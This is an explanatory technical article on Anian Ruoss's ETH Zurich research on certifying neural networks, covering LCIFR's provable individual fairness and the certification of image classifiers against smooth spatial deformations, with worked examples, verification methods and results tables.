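# Anian Ruoss's work at ETH Zurich on certified fairness and robustness of neural networks

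## What does it mean to certify a neural network, and what did Ruoss work on at ETH Zurich?

Anian Ruoss is a machine learning researcher who worked at ETH Zurich on mathematical proofs about the behaviour of neural networks before he joined DeepMind. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the trained network uses to classify inputs, so it is hard to predict what it will do with an input that was not among the examples. Certification is the attempt to prove what the network will do for one input and a stated set of variations on it.

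Ruoss is the first author of two papers on questions of this kind. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) shows how to train models for which one can often prove that a person is treated the same way as everyone who counts as similar to them. For example, such a proof can show that a bank's model that turned down a woman's loan application would also have turned her down if only her gender were different. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) gives the first method for proving that a classifier keeps its label for an image, such as a handwritten 3, however someone slightly bends the image.

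Both papers come from Martin Vechev's group, which was already working on such proofs. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) had applied abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs, to neural networks. The computer science bibliography dblp (*Anian Ruoss*) lists five papers that Ruoss wrote with Vechev, all co-authored by Mislav Balunović. The fairness paper (NeurIPS 2020) introduced a method and tool called LCIFR, and the paper on bent images followed at AAAI 2021. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (ICCV 2021), with Tobias Lorenz as first author, deals with networks that classify sets of points in three-dimensional space. The other two papers are about fairness. Balunović led *Fair Normalizing Flows* (ICLR 2022), and *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021; ECCV 2022) presents LASSI,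 a method for images. The April 2022 version of the LASSI paper gives Ruoss's affiliation as DeepMind, London. He did part of the work at ETH Zurich, according to a footnote. His later papers concern sequence models, language modelling as compression, chess without search and the evaluation of frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Someone who knows an image classifier's network can usually make it return a wrong label by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the search for it an attack. A successful attack produces an input on which the network fails, but an unsuccessful one doesn't show that no such input exists, because a better search might have found one.

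Trying every possible variation is impractical. An image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that allowing each pixel just two values gives 2^784 images.

The history of defences shows that the worry is practical. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen of the defences they examined, which had recently been published at leading conferences. The inventors of these defences had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, so no standard attack can serve as a final test. Ruoss and colleagues give this record of broken defences as their reason for wanting proofs in their paper on bent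 images.

The most successful defence without a proof is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe as a min-max problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An inner search looks for the allowed change to an example that most increases the network's error, and an outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. They restarted the inner search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and kept reaching similar error values, but acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. LCIFR also uses adversarial training, to make networks easier to certify before the proof is attempted.

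### What a certificate establishes

Let f be a classifier that gives each label j a score f_j(x) and returns the label with the highest score. The classifier is locally robust at x, within radius ε, if

argmax_j f_j(x′) = argmax_j f_j(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The distance here is the l-infinity distance, the largest difference in any single coordinate, so the points x′ fill a box around x. For an image, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. The formula does not require the label to be correct, so a classifier that labels a 3 as an 8 throughout the box is locally robust at that image. Many authors therefore put the true label on the right-hand side and count an input as robust only if the network also classifies it correctly.

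Certification turns the definition into a minimisation problem. Let y be the label at x. For each other label j, the task is to find the smallest value of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over the box. If that minimum is positive for every j, no other label scores as high as y anywhere in the box, which completes the proof. A proven lower bound can replace the exact minimum, as long as the bound is positive.

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. A certificate from an unsound verifier proves nothing. An incomplete verifier can still be useful, but when it returns no certificate, either the property is false or the method may have been too crude to prove it. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe attacks and proofs as two ways to bound the share of test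 inputs on which a network is robust. The share that withstands an attack is an upper bound, and the certification rate, the share for which a verifier finds a proof, is a lower bound.

A complete verifier can settle every image, either by finding an adversarial example or by certifying that none exists within the given radius. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this for an MNIST classifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, using a radius of 0.1 with pixel values from 0 to 1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and certified the rest.

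### Exact certificates

LCIFR uses their method, and the paper on bent images names it as the exact option for smaller networks. It applies to networks built from ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum x of their inputs and output v = max(x, 0), so negative sums become zero and positive ones stay the same. Because the weighted sums are linear, only the kink at zero prevents a solver for linear problems from handling the whole minimisation.

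Suppose that x can only lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If u is zero or less, the output is always 0. If l is zero or more, the output is always x. In both cases one linear equation describes the neuron, and Tjeng and colleagues call it stable. If l is negative and u positive, they add a variable i that must be 0 or 1, together with four constraints:

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ x,  v ≤ u·i,  v ≤ x − l(1 − i).

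When i = 1, the last constraint becomes v ≤ x. Combined with v ≥ x, this gives v = x, and since v cannot be negative, x must be at least 0. When i = 0, the third constraint becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0, and v ≥ x then requires x to be at most 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs (x, v) that the neuron can produce. Encoding every unstable neuron this way gives a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it.

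Complete verification is difficult because n unstable neurons allow up to 2^n settings of the variables i. A good solver discards most of these in bulk, but the worst case is still exponential. The problem is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

Verification is faster when l and u are tight, because tight bounds make more neurons stable. On one MNIST classifier, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image when they computed the bounds for the box around that image. When they computed them for all valid images instead, the average was 58 seconds, plus an hour of one-off preparation. With bounds fitted to the box, they could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of them stable.

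That figure somewhat overstates what the method can do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, argue that exact methods can handle networks of this size only when training has limited what the networks can express. Tjeng and colleagues also normally stopped the solver after 1,200 seconds on an input, and a complete verifier that runs out of time gives no answer, as can happen with an incomplete one.

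### Relaxation

The cheaper route starts from the same constraints. Let i take any value between 0 and 1, and the whole-number condition is gone. What remains for each unstable neuron is a triangle, bounded below by v ≥ 0 and v ≥ x and above by the straight line

v ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is a convex relaxation, a simpler convex shape that contains every pair (x, v) the neuron can produce, along with some that it cannot. Whatever holds for the whole triangle holds for the neuron, so the method remains sound. But it is no longer complete, because the minimum over the larger shape may be negative because of points that no real input reaches. The method then gives no certificate, even if the network is robust.

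Verifiers differ in how much of the triangle they keep. Interval propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, computed layer by layer. This is very fast, but the bounds are often too loose. DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built in Vechev's group, also keeps one lower and one upper linear bound for each neuron, written in terms of earlier neurons. The upper bound is the triangle's sloping upper edge. The lower bound is either v ≥ 0 or v ≥ x, whichever encloses the smaller area. Keeping both would be more precise, but the number of constraints could grow exponentially as DeepPoly traces the bounds back through the layers.

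Their small example shows how the linear bounds help. A network has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes r = max(a + b, 0) and s = max(a − b, 0), and the second computes t = max(r + s, 0) and w = max(r − s, 0). The scores of the two labels are t + w + 1 and w, and the task is to prove that the first score is always larger.

Take r + s first. Each of r and s lies between 0 and 2, so intervals alone put the sum between 0 and 4. But r and s cannot both be 2, since that would need b = 1 and b = −1 at once. DeepPoly's upper bounds are r ≤ 0.5(a + b) + 1 and s ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 1. Adding them makes b cancel and leaves r + s ≤ a + 2, which is at most 3. (The true maximum is 2, so some slack remains.)

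The same thing happens at the output. DeepPoly finds that the first score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges puts the difference between −1 and 5.5, which doesn't prove that the first score is always higher. Subtracting the expressions instead cancels w and leaves t + 1. Because t lies between 0 and 3, the difference lies between 1 and 4, so it is always positive and the network is certified. Tracing bounds back to the inputs like this is called back-substitution. The computation it takes for a single neuron grows with the number of layers and the square of the widest layer's size, far more slowly than the number of cases in a MILP.

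No known verifier is both fast and precise in general. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would. In practice, the strongest tools now combine the two approaches. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, relies on linear bounds and branch and bound. In branch and bound, a verifier whose bounds are too loose splits the problem into cases, for instance x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 at an unstable neuron, and computes new bounds for each case. α,β-CROWN reserves mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

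They also point to a gap in the usual meaning of soundness. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so an input very close to the border between two labels may get one label in the proof and the other on the machine. Unlike these verifiers, DeepPoly allows for rounding error.

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for these methods. It replaces a classifier with a new one that, for an input x, returns the label the original gives most often when random Gaussian noise is added to x. If that label wins by a large enough margin, the smoothed classifier provably keeps it within a certain Euclidean distance of x. Sampling can only estimate the margin, however, so the proof holds with high probability, not with certainty. Cohen and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, where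 their classifier was certifiably correct on 49% of images for changes of Euclidean length below 0.5. In the paper on bent images, Ruoss and colleagues distinguished their work from this approach because its guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the smoothed model. LASSI nevertheless adopted it later, because exact solvers could not handle networks large enough for photographs of faces.

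## How can a data owner guarantee fair treatment in models that others will train?

A credit bureau that supplies data to banks does not control the models the banks build with that data. LCIFR lets the bureau transform its data so that a bank can prove, for one applicant at a time, that its model gives everyone similar to that applicant the same answer. The proof uses the exact certificates described above, but the set around the input contains people whom a regulator wants treated alike instead of slightly altered copies of an image.

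### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

Group fairness compares statistics between groups. Its best-known form, statistical parity, requires, for example, that men and women receive loans at the same rate. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued that statistical parity does too little for individuals. A firm can interview plenty of minority candidates but take little care to invite the best ones, then cite the poor results as a reason to hire fewer. An advertiser can show an advert to both groups equally often, but choose people who probably want the product from one group and people who probably don't from the other.

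Their alternative, individual fairness, requires similar treatment for similar people. It needs a metric m(x, x′) that measures how much two people differ for the purposes of the task. The classifier M may make random choices, so M(x) is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the requirement is

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ m(x, x′) for every pair x, x′,

where D is a distance between distributions. With the statistical distance as D, two applicants who are 0.1 apart may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of a loan.

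Most of the difficulty now lies in choosing the metric. Dwork and colleagues call access to a justified metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and imagine that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one. Individual fairness can also fail where parity would help. Suppose most members of a minority have low credit scores and the metric places low and high scorers far apart. A hostile lender could then drive away most of the minority by showing all low scorers a repellent advert, without treating similar people differently.

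### The regulator, the producer and the consumer

LCIFR takes its division of labour from *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017). In that paper's loan example, a government authority is the data regulator, a credit bureau is the data producer and a bank is the data user, which Ruoss and colleagues call the consumer. The bank mainly wants accurate predictions, so the scheme doesn't rely on it to ensure fairness. Other columns, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, can reveal race, so deleting the race column would not be enough. The producer therefore passes every record through an encoder, and the consumer sees only the output, the latent representation.

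McNamara and colleagues proved statistical guarantees, which depend on how the data are distributed across the population. LCIFR instead certifies fair treatment for a particular person, whatever the rest of the population looks like.

The regulator's part is to write the similarity constraint, a formula φ(x, x′) that is true when two people count as similar. Ruoss and colleagues use this example:

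φ(x, x′) = (x_i = x′_i for every category i except race) and (|x_j − x′_j| ≤ α for every number j).

Two people are similar if all their categorical attributes except race match and none of their numerical attributes, such as income, differ by more than α. This replaces the graded metric with a yes-or-no test, and similar treatment now means receiving the same label.

Regulators can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not", so they can express contestable definitions of similarity. One constraint in the experiments divides law students into white and non-white groups and ranks the students in each group by grades. Students from different groups count as similar if their ranks differ by less than 24, even when their grades are far apart.

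### Training the encoder

Write E for the encoder. The producer wants similar people to end up close together:

if φ(x, x′), then ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖∞ ≤ d.

Producer and consumer agree on the target latent distance d. (The paper calls it δ, and uses γ for the fairness weight that appears below as c.)

A formula that is either true or false gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, another system from ETH Zurich, solve this by translating logic into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. The main rules are

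L(s ≤ t) = max(s − t, 0),  L(A and B) = L(A) + L(B),  L(A or B) = L(A) · L(B).

Losses are never negative, so a sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero if either is. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the formula is true. "If φ, then the representations are close" is equivalent to "not φ, or the representations are close", so its loss is a product. The encoder can change only the factor max(‖E(x) − E(x′)‖∞ − d, 0), the amount by which the latent distance exceeds the target.

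Training then alternates between two steps, as in adversarial training, but with similar people in place of altered images. The first step searches for a person similar to x whose representation lies more than d away. It starts from a candidate x′ and makes 25 gradient updates, after each one moving any number that has left its permitted range back to the edge of that range. Fischer and colleagues use this kind of projection because an optimiser that has to balance such limits against another term in the loss tends to reduce only one of the two. The second step adjusts the encoder to bring the two representations closer.

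Categorical attributes such as race need separate treatment. The data represent race as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the person's own category and 0 everywhere else. If each entry may change by at most 0.3, the search can reach (0.7, 0.3, 0, …), which still represents the original race. If each may change by up to 0.9, it can reach (0.9, 0.9, …, 0.9), which doesn't represent any race. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let every entry take any value from 0 to 1 and rescale the list so that its entries sum to 1. The search can still produce someone who is half one race and half another, but this doesn't invalidate the proofs because the certification step allows only whole categories.

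An encoder that sends everybody to the same point would satisfy the constraint perfectly and be useless. The producer therefore trains an auxiliary classifier q alongside it, which predicts the label y from the representation, and minimises the average of

L_class(q(E(x)), y) + c · L_fair(x).

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second is the DL2 loss. A larger c puts more weight on fairness. The producer needs labels for this, which is a real restriction. McNamara and colleagues had designed their scheme to work without labels, because a bank may derive them from its own record of past loans.

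The consumer then trains a classifier h on the representations, using adversarial training against shifts of up to d in each latent coordinate, and doesn't need to know φ to do so.

### Proving that similar people get the same label

Training encourages the encoder to keep similar people within d, but cannot guarantee it for everyone. For each person x, the producer therefore computes how far away similar people can actually end up. Let S(x) be the set of everyone similar to x, including people who appear in no dataset, and let z = E(x). The producer finds

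ε = max ‖z − E(x′)‖∞ over all x′ in S(x).

The producer computes the radius of the smallest box centred on z that contains the representations of all similar people. The set of similar people, S(x), is usually infinite because numerical attributes can vary continuously, so the producer solves a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) for each latent coordinate and takes the largest result as the radius. The MILP models the encoder's ReLU neurons exactly. Each categorical attribute that may vary becomes a set of binary variables that sum to 1, and each numerical attribute has a lower and an upper limit.

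The consumer receives z and ε and tries to certify that h is locally robust at z within radius ε, meaning that h gives every point in the box the same label y as z.

By the theorem, if this holds, the complete model M(x) = h(E(x)) satisfies M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in S(x). This is because the choice of ε puts every similar person's representation in the box, and every point in the box receives label y. Neither party has to examine the other's network.

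The paper's theorem calls y the "true label", but the proof sets it to M(x), the model's own prediction. As with images, the certified label can be wrong. A model that wrongly rejects a reliable borrower can still have a certificate for her if it would also reject everyone similar to her.

A small invented example shows both steps. A person has one number, a = 1, and one category, g = 0. Similar people have a between 0.7 and 1.3 and either value of g. The encoder computes

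E(a, g) = (a + 0.1g, 0.5a − 0.1g),

so z = (1, 0.5). Among similar people, the first coordinate ranges from 0.7 to 1.4 and the second from 0.25 to 0.65. The largest departure from z is 0.4, so ε = 0.4, and the box runs from 0.6 to 1.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.9 in the second.

Suppose the consumer approves a loan when z₁ + z₂ − 0.6 > 0. The lowest value in the box is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is positive, so the consumer has a certificate. If the consumer raises the threshold to 0.8, the lowest value is −0.1 and certification fails. The new rule is still fair to this person, because for real people g cancels and z₁ + z₂ equals 1.5a. The lowest-scoring similar person therefore gets 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.25, which is still positive.

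The proof failed because the box is a convex relaxation and contains points that don't correspond to any similar person. Some of these extra points come from using one radius for every coordinate. Using separate radii of 0.4 and 0.25, which the producer has already computed, would raise the lowest value to 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.05, and the proof would succeed.

### Results

Ruoss and colleagues tested LCIFR on six datasets about people or communities. The small encoder had 20 latent coordinates and one hidden layer of 20 neurons (no hidden layer for Law School), and the consumer used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The baseline had the same design but left out the fairness loss (c = 0).

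Under the "noise" constraint, people are similar if their numerical attributes differ by at most 0.3 standard deviations, or about four years for age in the Adult census data. Under the "category" constraint, they are similar if they differ only in chosen attributes such as gender or race. "Category plus noise" allows both kinds of difference.

The table gives the baseline first and LCIFR second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%.

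| Dataset and constraint | Certified (%) | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, category plus noise | 24.7 → 97.3 | 80.7 → 80.7 | 77.2 → 76.5 |
| Adult, noise | 59.0 → 97.8 | 83.0 → 81.4 | 74.5 → 70.9 |
| Law School, category plus noise | 11.6 → 28.9 | 84.4 → 84.5 | 76.1 → 75.5 |
| German credit, category plus noise | 68.0 → 95.5 | 76.0 → 70.0 | 69.2 → 49.8 |

The strongest result is on the Health dataset, where the task is to predict ten-year mortality from insurance claims. Nearly every patient received a certificate, with almost no loss in either measure of accuracy. The result on the Law School dataset is much weaker, which the paper attributes to a low fairness weight of 0.1.

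Under ordinary training, 75.3% of the Health patients have no proof of fair treatment, but the baseline may still treat many of them fairly, like the rule with 0.8 in the example. The proof can fail because nothing in the baseline's training keeps the boxes small. Part of LCIFR's gain may therefore come from making fairness easier to prove.

The German credit result is much less impressive than its certification rate suggests. Giving every test applicant the more common label would be right for 71.0% of them, and LCIFR was right for 70.0%. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy together imply that it gave 196 of the 200 applicants the same label. A classifier that treats nearly everyone the same is easy to certify. Dwork and colleagues had already noted that treating everyone identically always satisfies their condition. Zhang and Sun (2025) use this fact in *Correct-By-Construction* to build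 a provably fair network by setting every weight to zero.

The failure on German credit depends on the constraint, however. In the loan example at the start, two applicants count as similar if they match in everything but gender. Under that constraint, LCIFR certified all 200 applicants, and balanced accuracy fell only slightly, from the baseline's 69.2% to 68.3%.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested whether one representation could serve tasks the producer had not planned for. They removed the patients' medical condition groups from the Health data and trained the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the remaining attributes. Consumers then trained classifiers for the original mortality task and for each of the five most common condition groups. The certified share ranged from 86.1% to 98.4%, and accuracy from 72.4% to 75.4%.

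Balanced accuracy on the six tasks ranged from 56.0% to 70.8%, and the lower it was, the higher the certified share. On the task with the highest certified share, the classifier's accuracy was 72.4%, just below the 72.5% it would have reached by always answering "no". This pattern fits the suspicion that less informative classifiers are easier to certify, but six tasks are too few to confirm it.

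Certification took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average for these small networks. For a larger encoder, with 200 hidden neurons and 200 latent coordinates, the exact solver took 31.9 seconds and certified 92.6% of people in the Adult data under the noise constraint. Relaxing the MILP to a linear program cut the time to 1.13 seconds and reduced the certified share only slightly, to 91.4%.

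### Objections from the reviewers

One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Ruoss and colleagues' paper objected that the consumer has to know about fairness and train robustly, whereas methods for group-fair representations let the consumer train however it likes. Ruoss and colleagues replied with an experiment. For logistic regression, robust training raised the certified share by at most about 7 percentage points. For a classifier with two hidden layers of 20 neurons on the Health data, it raised the share from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This largely confirms the objection, because a consumer who trains a neural network without robust training loses about half of the certificates, although the rest are still valid.

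Another reviewer asked about indirect discrimination, where a model uses an attribute such as neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Ruoss and colleagues answered that LCIFR needs no model of cause and effect, which makes it easier to apply but rules out causal claims. Under the example constraint, two applicants who differ only in race live in the same neighbourhood, so a model that penalises that neighbourhood can still receive certificates for both. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to let neighbourhood vary.

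The third reviewer, the most critical, doubted that the work was new enough, since it borrows the logical loss, the min-max training and the robustness proofs. Ruoss and colleagues replied that these parts had let them solve an open problem, which was to prove individual fairness across two separately trained models. The second reviewer had likewise counted the combination as a contribution. That seems right because, although the theorem is simple, no single borrowed part would have provided the guarantee.

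The same reviewer was suspicious that fairness sometimes seemed not to reduce accuracy. In response, Ruoss and colleagues varied the fairness weight c on the Crime data, where the task is to predict whether a community has more violent crime than the median. Raising c from 0 to 5 lifted the certified share from 6.15% to 61.28% and left accuracy at 84.36%. At c = 20 the share reached 100%, but accuracy fell to 50.77% because the classifier made the same prediction for every community. Ruoss and colleagues advise producers to raise c until accuracy drops below what they need.

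The reviewer also objected that the only comparison was with the method's own baseline. The committee accepted the paper and encouraged Ruoss and colleagues to add other comparisons, but the final version has none. They explain that rival methods either define similarity differently or use components that verifiers cannot handle efficiently. That is a reasonable justification for not comparing certification rates, but another method might have treated as many people fairly, without proofs, while losing less accuracy.

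### Limits that the paper acknowledges

Ruoss and colleagues write that individual fairness is "far from sufficient to provide any ethical guarantees". A model that treats everyone equally badly still satisfies it. Even a careful regulator may also write an unconscious bias into the similarity constraint, and the certificates will then enforce that bias.

The scheme also depends on an honest producer. The consumer sees neither the original record nor the constraint, so it has to trust the radius ε that the producer reports. If that radius is too small, the consumer can do its part of the proof correctly and still end up with a certificate that leaves out some of the people it was supposed to protect.

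## How can a classifier be proved to withstand every small deformation of an image?

For images, the set around the input should contain the pictures that a person would take for the original. A box of pixel values works for slight changes in brightness but badly for movement. Suppose a white pen stroke on a black background shifts sideways by half a pixel. Hardly anyone would notice, yet the pixels along its edges change by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a box that contains the shifted image needs a radius of about 0.5. A box of radius 0.5 around any image also contains a uniform grey rectangle, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A classifier therefore can't be robust in boxes this large around both a 3 and an 8 unless it gives them the same label.

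Ruoss and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how far pixels move, whatever that does to their values.

### Displacement and smoothness

Ruoss and his colleagues describe a deformation by a vector field, which gives each pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement (v, w). The pixel's new value is the value of the original image at the displaced point. That point usually falls between pixels, so they use bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Each pixel's weight is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance), where the distances are measured from that pixel to the point. For example, if the point is a quarter of the way from one pixel to its right-hand neighbour, the first pixel has a weight of three quarters and the neighbour has a weight of one quarter.

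The displacement bound δ, measured in pixels, limits how far any pixel may move. In most of the experiments it applies to each coordinate separately, so v and w both lie between −δ and δ.

This bound alone still allows unnatural images, because neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions. In the paper's opening example, a handwritten digit looks visibly pixelated after a deformation with δ = 1. The flow bound γ prevents this by requiring that

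|v − v′| ≤ γ and |w − w′| ≤ γ

for every pixel and each of its neighbours above, below, left and right. A translation moves all pixels equally, so its flow is 0. With γ = 0.25, the same digit still looks natural when pixels move by up to 3, although the network mislabels it.

Earlier proofs covered transformations with a few parameters shared by all pixels. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which handles transformations such as rotation, and combinations of them. It bounds each pixel's value by linear functions of the shared parameters, such as the angle, and finds these functions by combining sampling with optimisation. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended randomised smoothing to rotations and translations. A vector field on an MNIST image,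 by contrast, has two separate parameters for each pixel, or 1,568 in total.

### Exact bounds for each pixel

Suppose for now that there is no flow bound, so every pixel moves independently. The verifier then needs the lowest and highest value each pixel can take.

The pixel positions form a grid of square cells. Within one cell, the interpolated value is

A + Bv + Cw + Dvw,

where the four constants depend on the pixels at the cell's corners. If v stays fixed, this expression is linear in w. From any point inside the reachable part of the cell, one can therefore move vertically to the edge in one direction without lowering the value, and in the other direction without raising it. The extremes always lie on the boundary, which leaves only a few candidate points to check.

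If δ limits each coordinate separately, the pixel can move anywhere within a square, and the part of that square inside a cell is a rectangle. Either v or w is constant along each side of the rectangle, so the value changes linearly there and the extremes are at the corners.

If δ limits |v| + |w|, the reachable region is a diamond. On a slanted side, w = ±v + a, and substituting this gives a quadratic,

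(A + Ca) + (B ± C + Da)v ± Dv².

Its graph is a parabola, whose turning point becomes a candidate if it lies on that side. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the term Da, which multiplying out produces.)

If δ limits the Euclidean length, the region is a disc. Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding extremes along a curve, lead to a polynomial of degree 4 whose roots give the candidates for the extremes on the circle. Ruoss and colleagues warn that approximate roots, such as those from Newton's method, would not guarantee soundness. They use the Durand–Kerner method, but it is also iterative, so the bounds for the disc are exact only up to a numerical error. The main results use the square, so neither this error nor the missing term affects them.

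For greyscale images, the resulting intervals are exact. Each pixel can take every value between its extremes independently of the others, so every image in the box comes from some vector field. Combining these intervals with an exact MILP gives a complete verifier. In one example in the appendix, an attack with δ = 0.3 failed, but the MILP didn't certify the image either. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that an adversarial deformation must exist, which follows as long as the solver did not time out.

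In a colour image, the red, green and blue values of a pixel come from the same displaced point, so the box includes colours that no displacement produces. To estimate how much larger the box is than necessary, Ruoss and colleagues sampled 10,000 vector fields with δ = 1 and compared the range of values they saw with the computed intervals. The samples covered 98.84% of the intervals on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and 98.76% on ImageNet, which they take as evidence that the bounds are reasonably tight. But the samples covered only 99.10% on MNIST, where the intervals are exact, so the gap seems to come mainly from sampling. Because the test compares only intervals, it can't detect the impossible colours, and how much larger the box is than necessary remains unknown.

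### Adding the flow bound

The flow bound concerns displacements, whereas the verifier works with pixel values. To connect them, Ruoss and colleagues bound each pixel's value from below and above by planes:

λ₀ + λ₁v + λ₂w ≤ pixel value ≤ υ₀ + υ₁v + υ₂w.

A linear program finds the lower plane by minimizing its total gap from the pixel's value at the candidate points, while keeping the plane at or below that value at each point. The plane then stays at or below the pixel's value throughout the square, because subtracting a plane from A + Bv + Cw + Dvw leaves an expression of the same form, which also has its minimum at a corner. The same method gives the upper plane.

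DeepPoly's back-substitution ends with a weighted sum of pixel values. Normally DeepPoly bounds this sum by inserting the lowest or highest value of each pixel separately. The new method instead solves another linear program, which also contains the displacements, the planes and the flow constraints between neighbours. For the MILP, it adds the same variables and constraints to the existing program.

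DeepG had already used linear bounds of this kind, and there the bounds alone link the pixels because one angle moves them all. When each pixel has its own displacement, the planes link the pixels only once the flow constraints are added. The planes also allow some values that the pixels can't take, so even the MILP is no longer complete when the flow is bounded.

### A worked example

The paper illustrates this with a network that reads two neighbouring pixels, p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.5, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. Brightness changes only horizontally. By moving half a pixel to either side, p₀ can take values from 0 to 0.25 and p₁ from 0.25 to 0.75. The network computes

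r = max(2p₀ − p₁ + 0.25, 0),  s = max(p₁ − p₀ + 0.125, 0),

and gives the correct label the score s − r and the other label the score −2r. The first score is higher whenever r + s is positive.

Intervals alone put r between 0 and 0.5 and s between 0.125 and 0.875. The correct label's score then lies between −0.375 and 0.875, and the other label's score between −1 and 0. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails.

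Linear bounds prove that the margin r + s is positive. Since r is never negative and s is at least p₁ − p₀ + 0.125, the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125.

Now change the 0.125 in the formula for s to −0.125. The same argument gives a lower bound of −0.125, which proves nothing. Let v₀ and v₁ be the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. The planes give p₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v₀ and p₁ = 0.5 + 0.5v₁, so

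r + s ≥ p₁ − p₀ − 0.125 ≥ 0.25 + 0.5v₁ − 0.25v₀.

With v₁ = −0.5 and v₀ = 0.5, the right-hand side is still −0.125. In this worst case the pixels move towards each other until both take their value from the same point, and their displacements differ by 1. The flow bound allows a difference of only 0.25. Rewriting the expression as

0.25 + 0.25v₁ + 0.25(v₁ − v₀)

shows that it is now at least 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625, so the network is certified.

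The example is a little misleading about why smoothness helps. The two sums inside r and s add up to p₀ + 0.125, and r and s are each at least as large as the sum inside them. The margin is therefore at least 0.125 for every combination of pixel values in the box, whether or not the deformation is smooth. An exact verifier would have certified the second network without a flow bound. DeepPoly needed one because it had replaced r with its lower bound of 0.

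### Results

Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly chosen test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives certification rates for δ = 0.4, with each network's accuracy on the full test set. PGD is the attack used for adversarial training, here against vector fields with δ = 0.5. DiffAI is a training method designed to make networks provably robust, here against pixel noise. The team released the code as part of the *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, the verification tool of Vechev's group, the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich.

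| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | Verifier | No flow bound (%) | γ = 0.1 (%) | γ = 0.01 (%) | γ = 0.001 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall, PGD | 97.53 | DeepPoly | 6 | 40 | 75 | 77 |
| | | MILP | 89 | 91 | 98 | 99 |
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 97.03 | DeepPoly | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| | | MILP | 84 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, DiffAI | 42.60 | DeepPoly | 31 | 32 | 35 | 37 |
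| | | MILP | 38 | 46 | 67 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed, DiffAI | 43.57 | DeepPoly | 36 | 37 | 43 | 43 |
| | | MILP | 42 | 51 | 57 | 58 |

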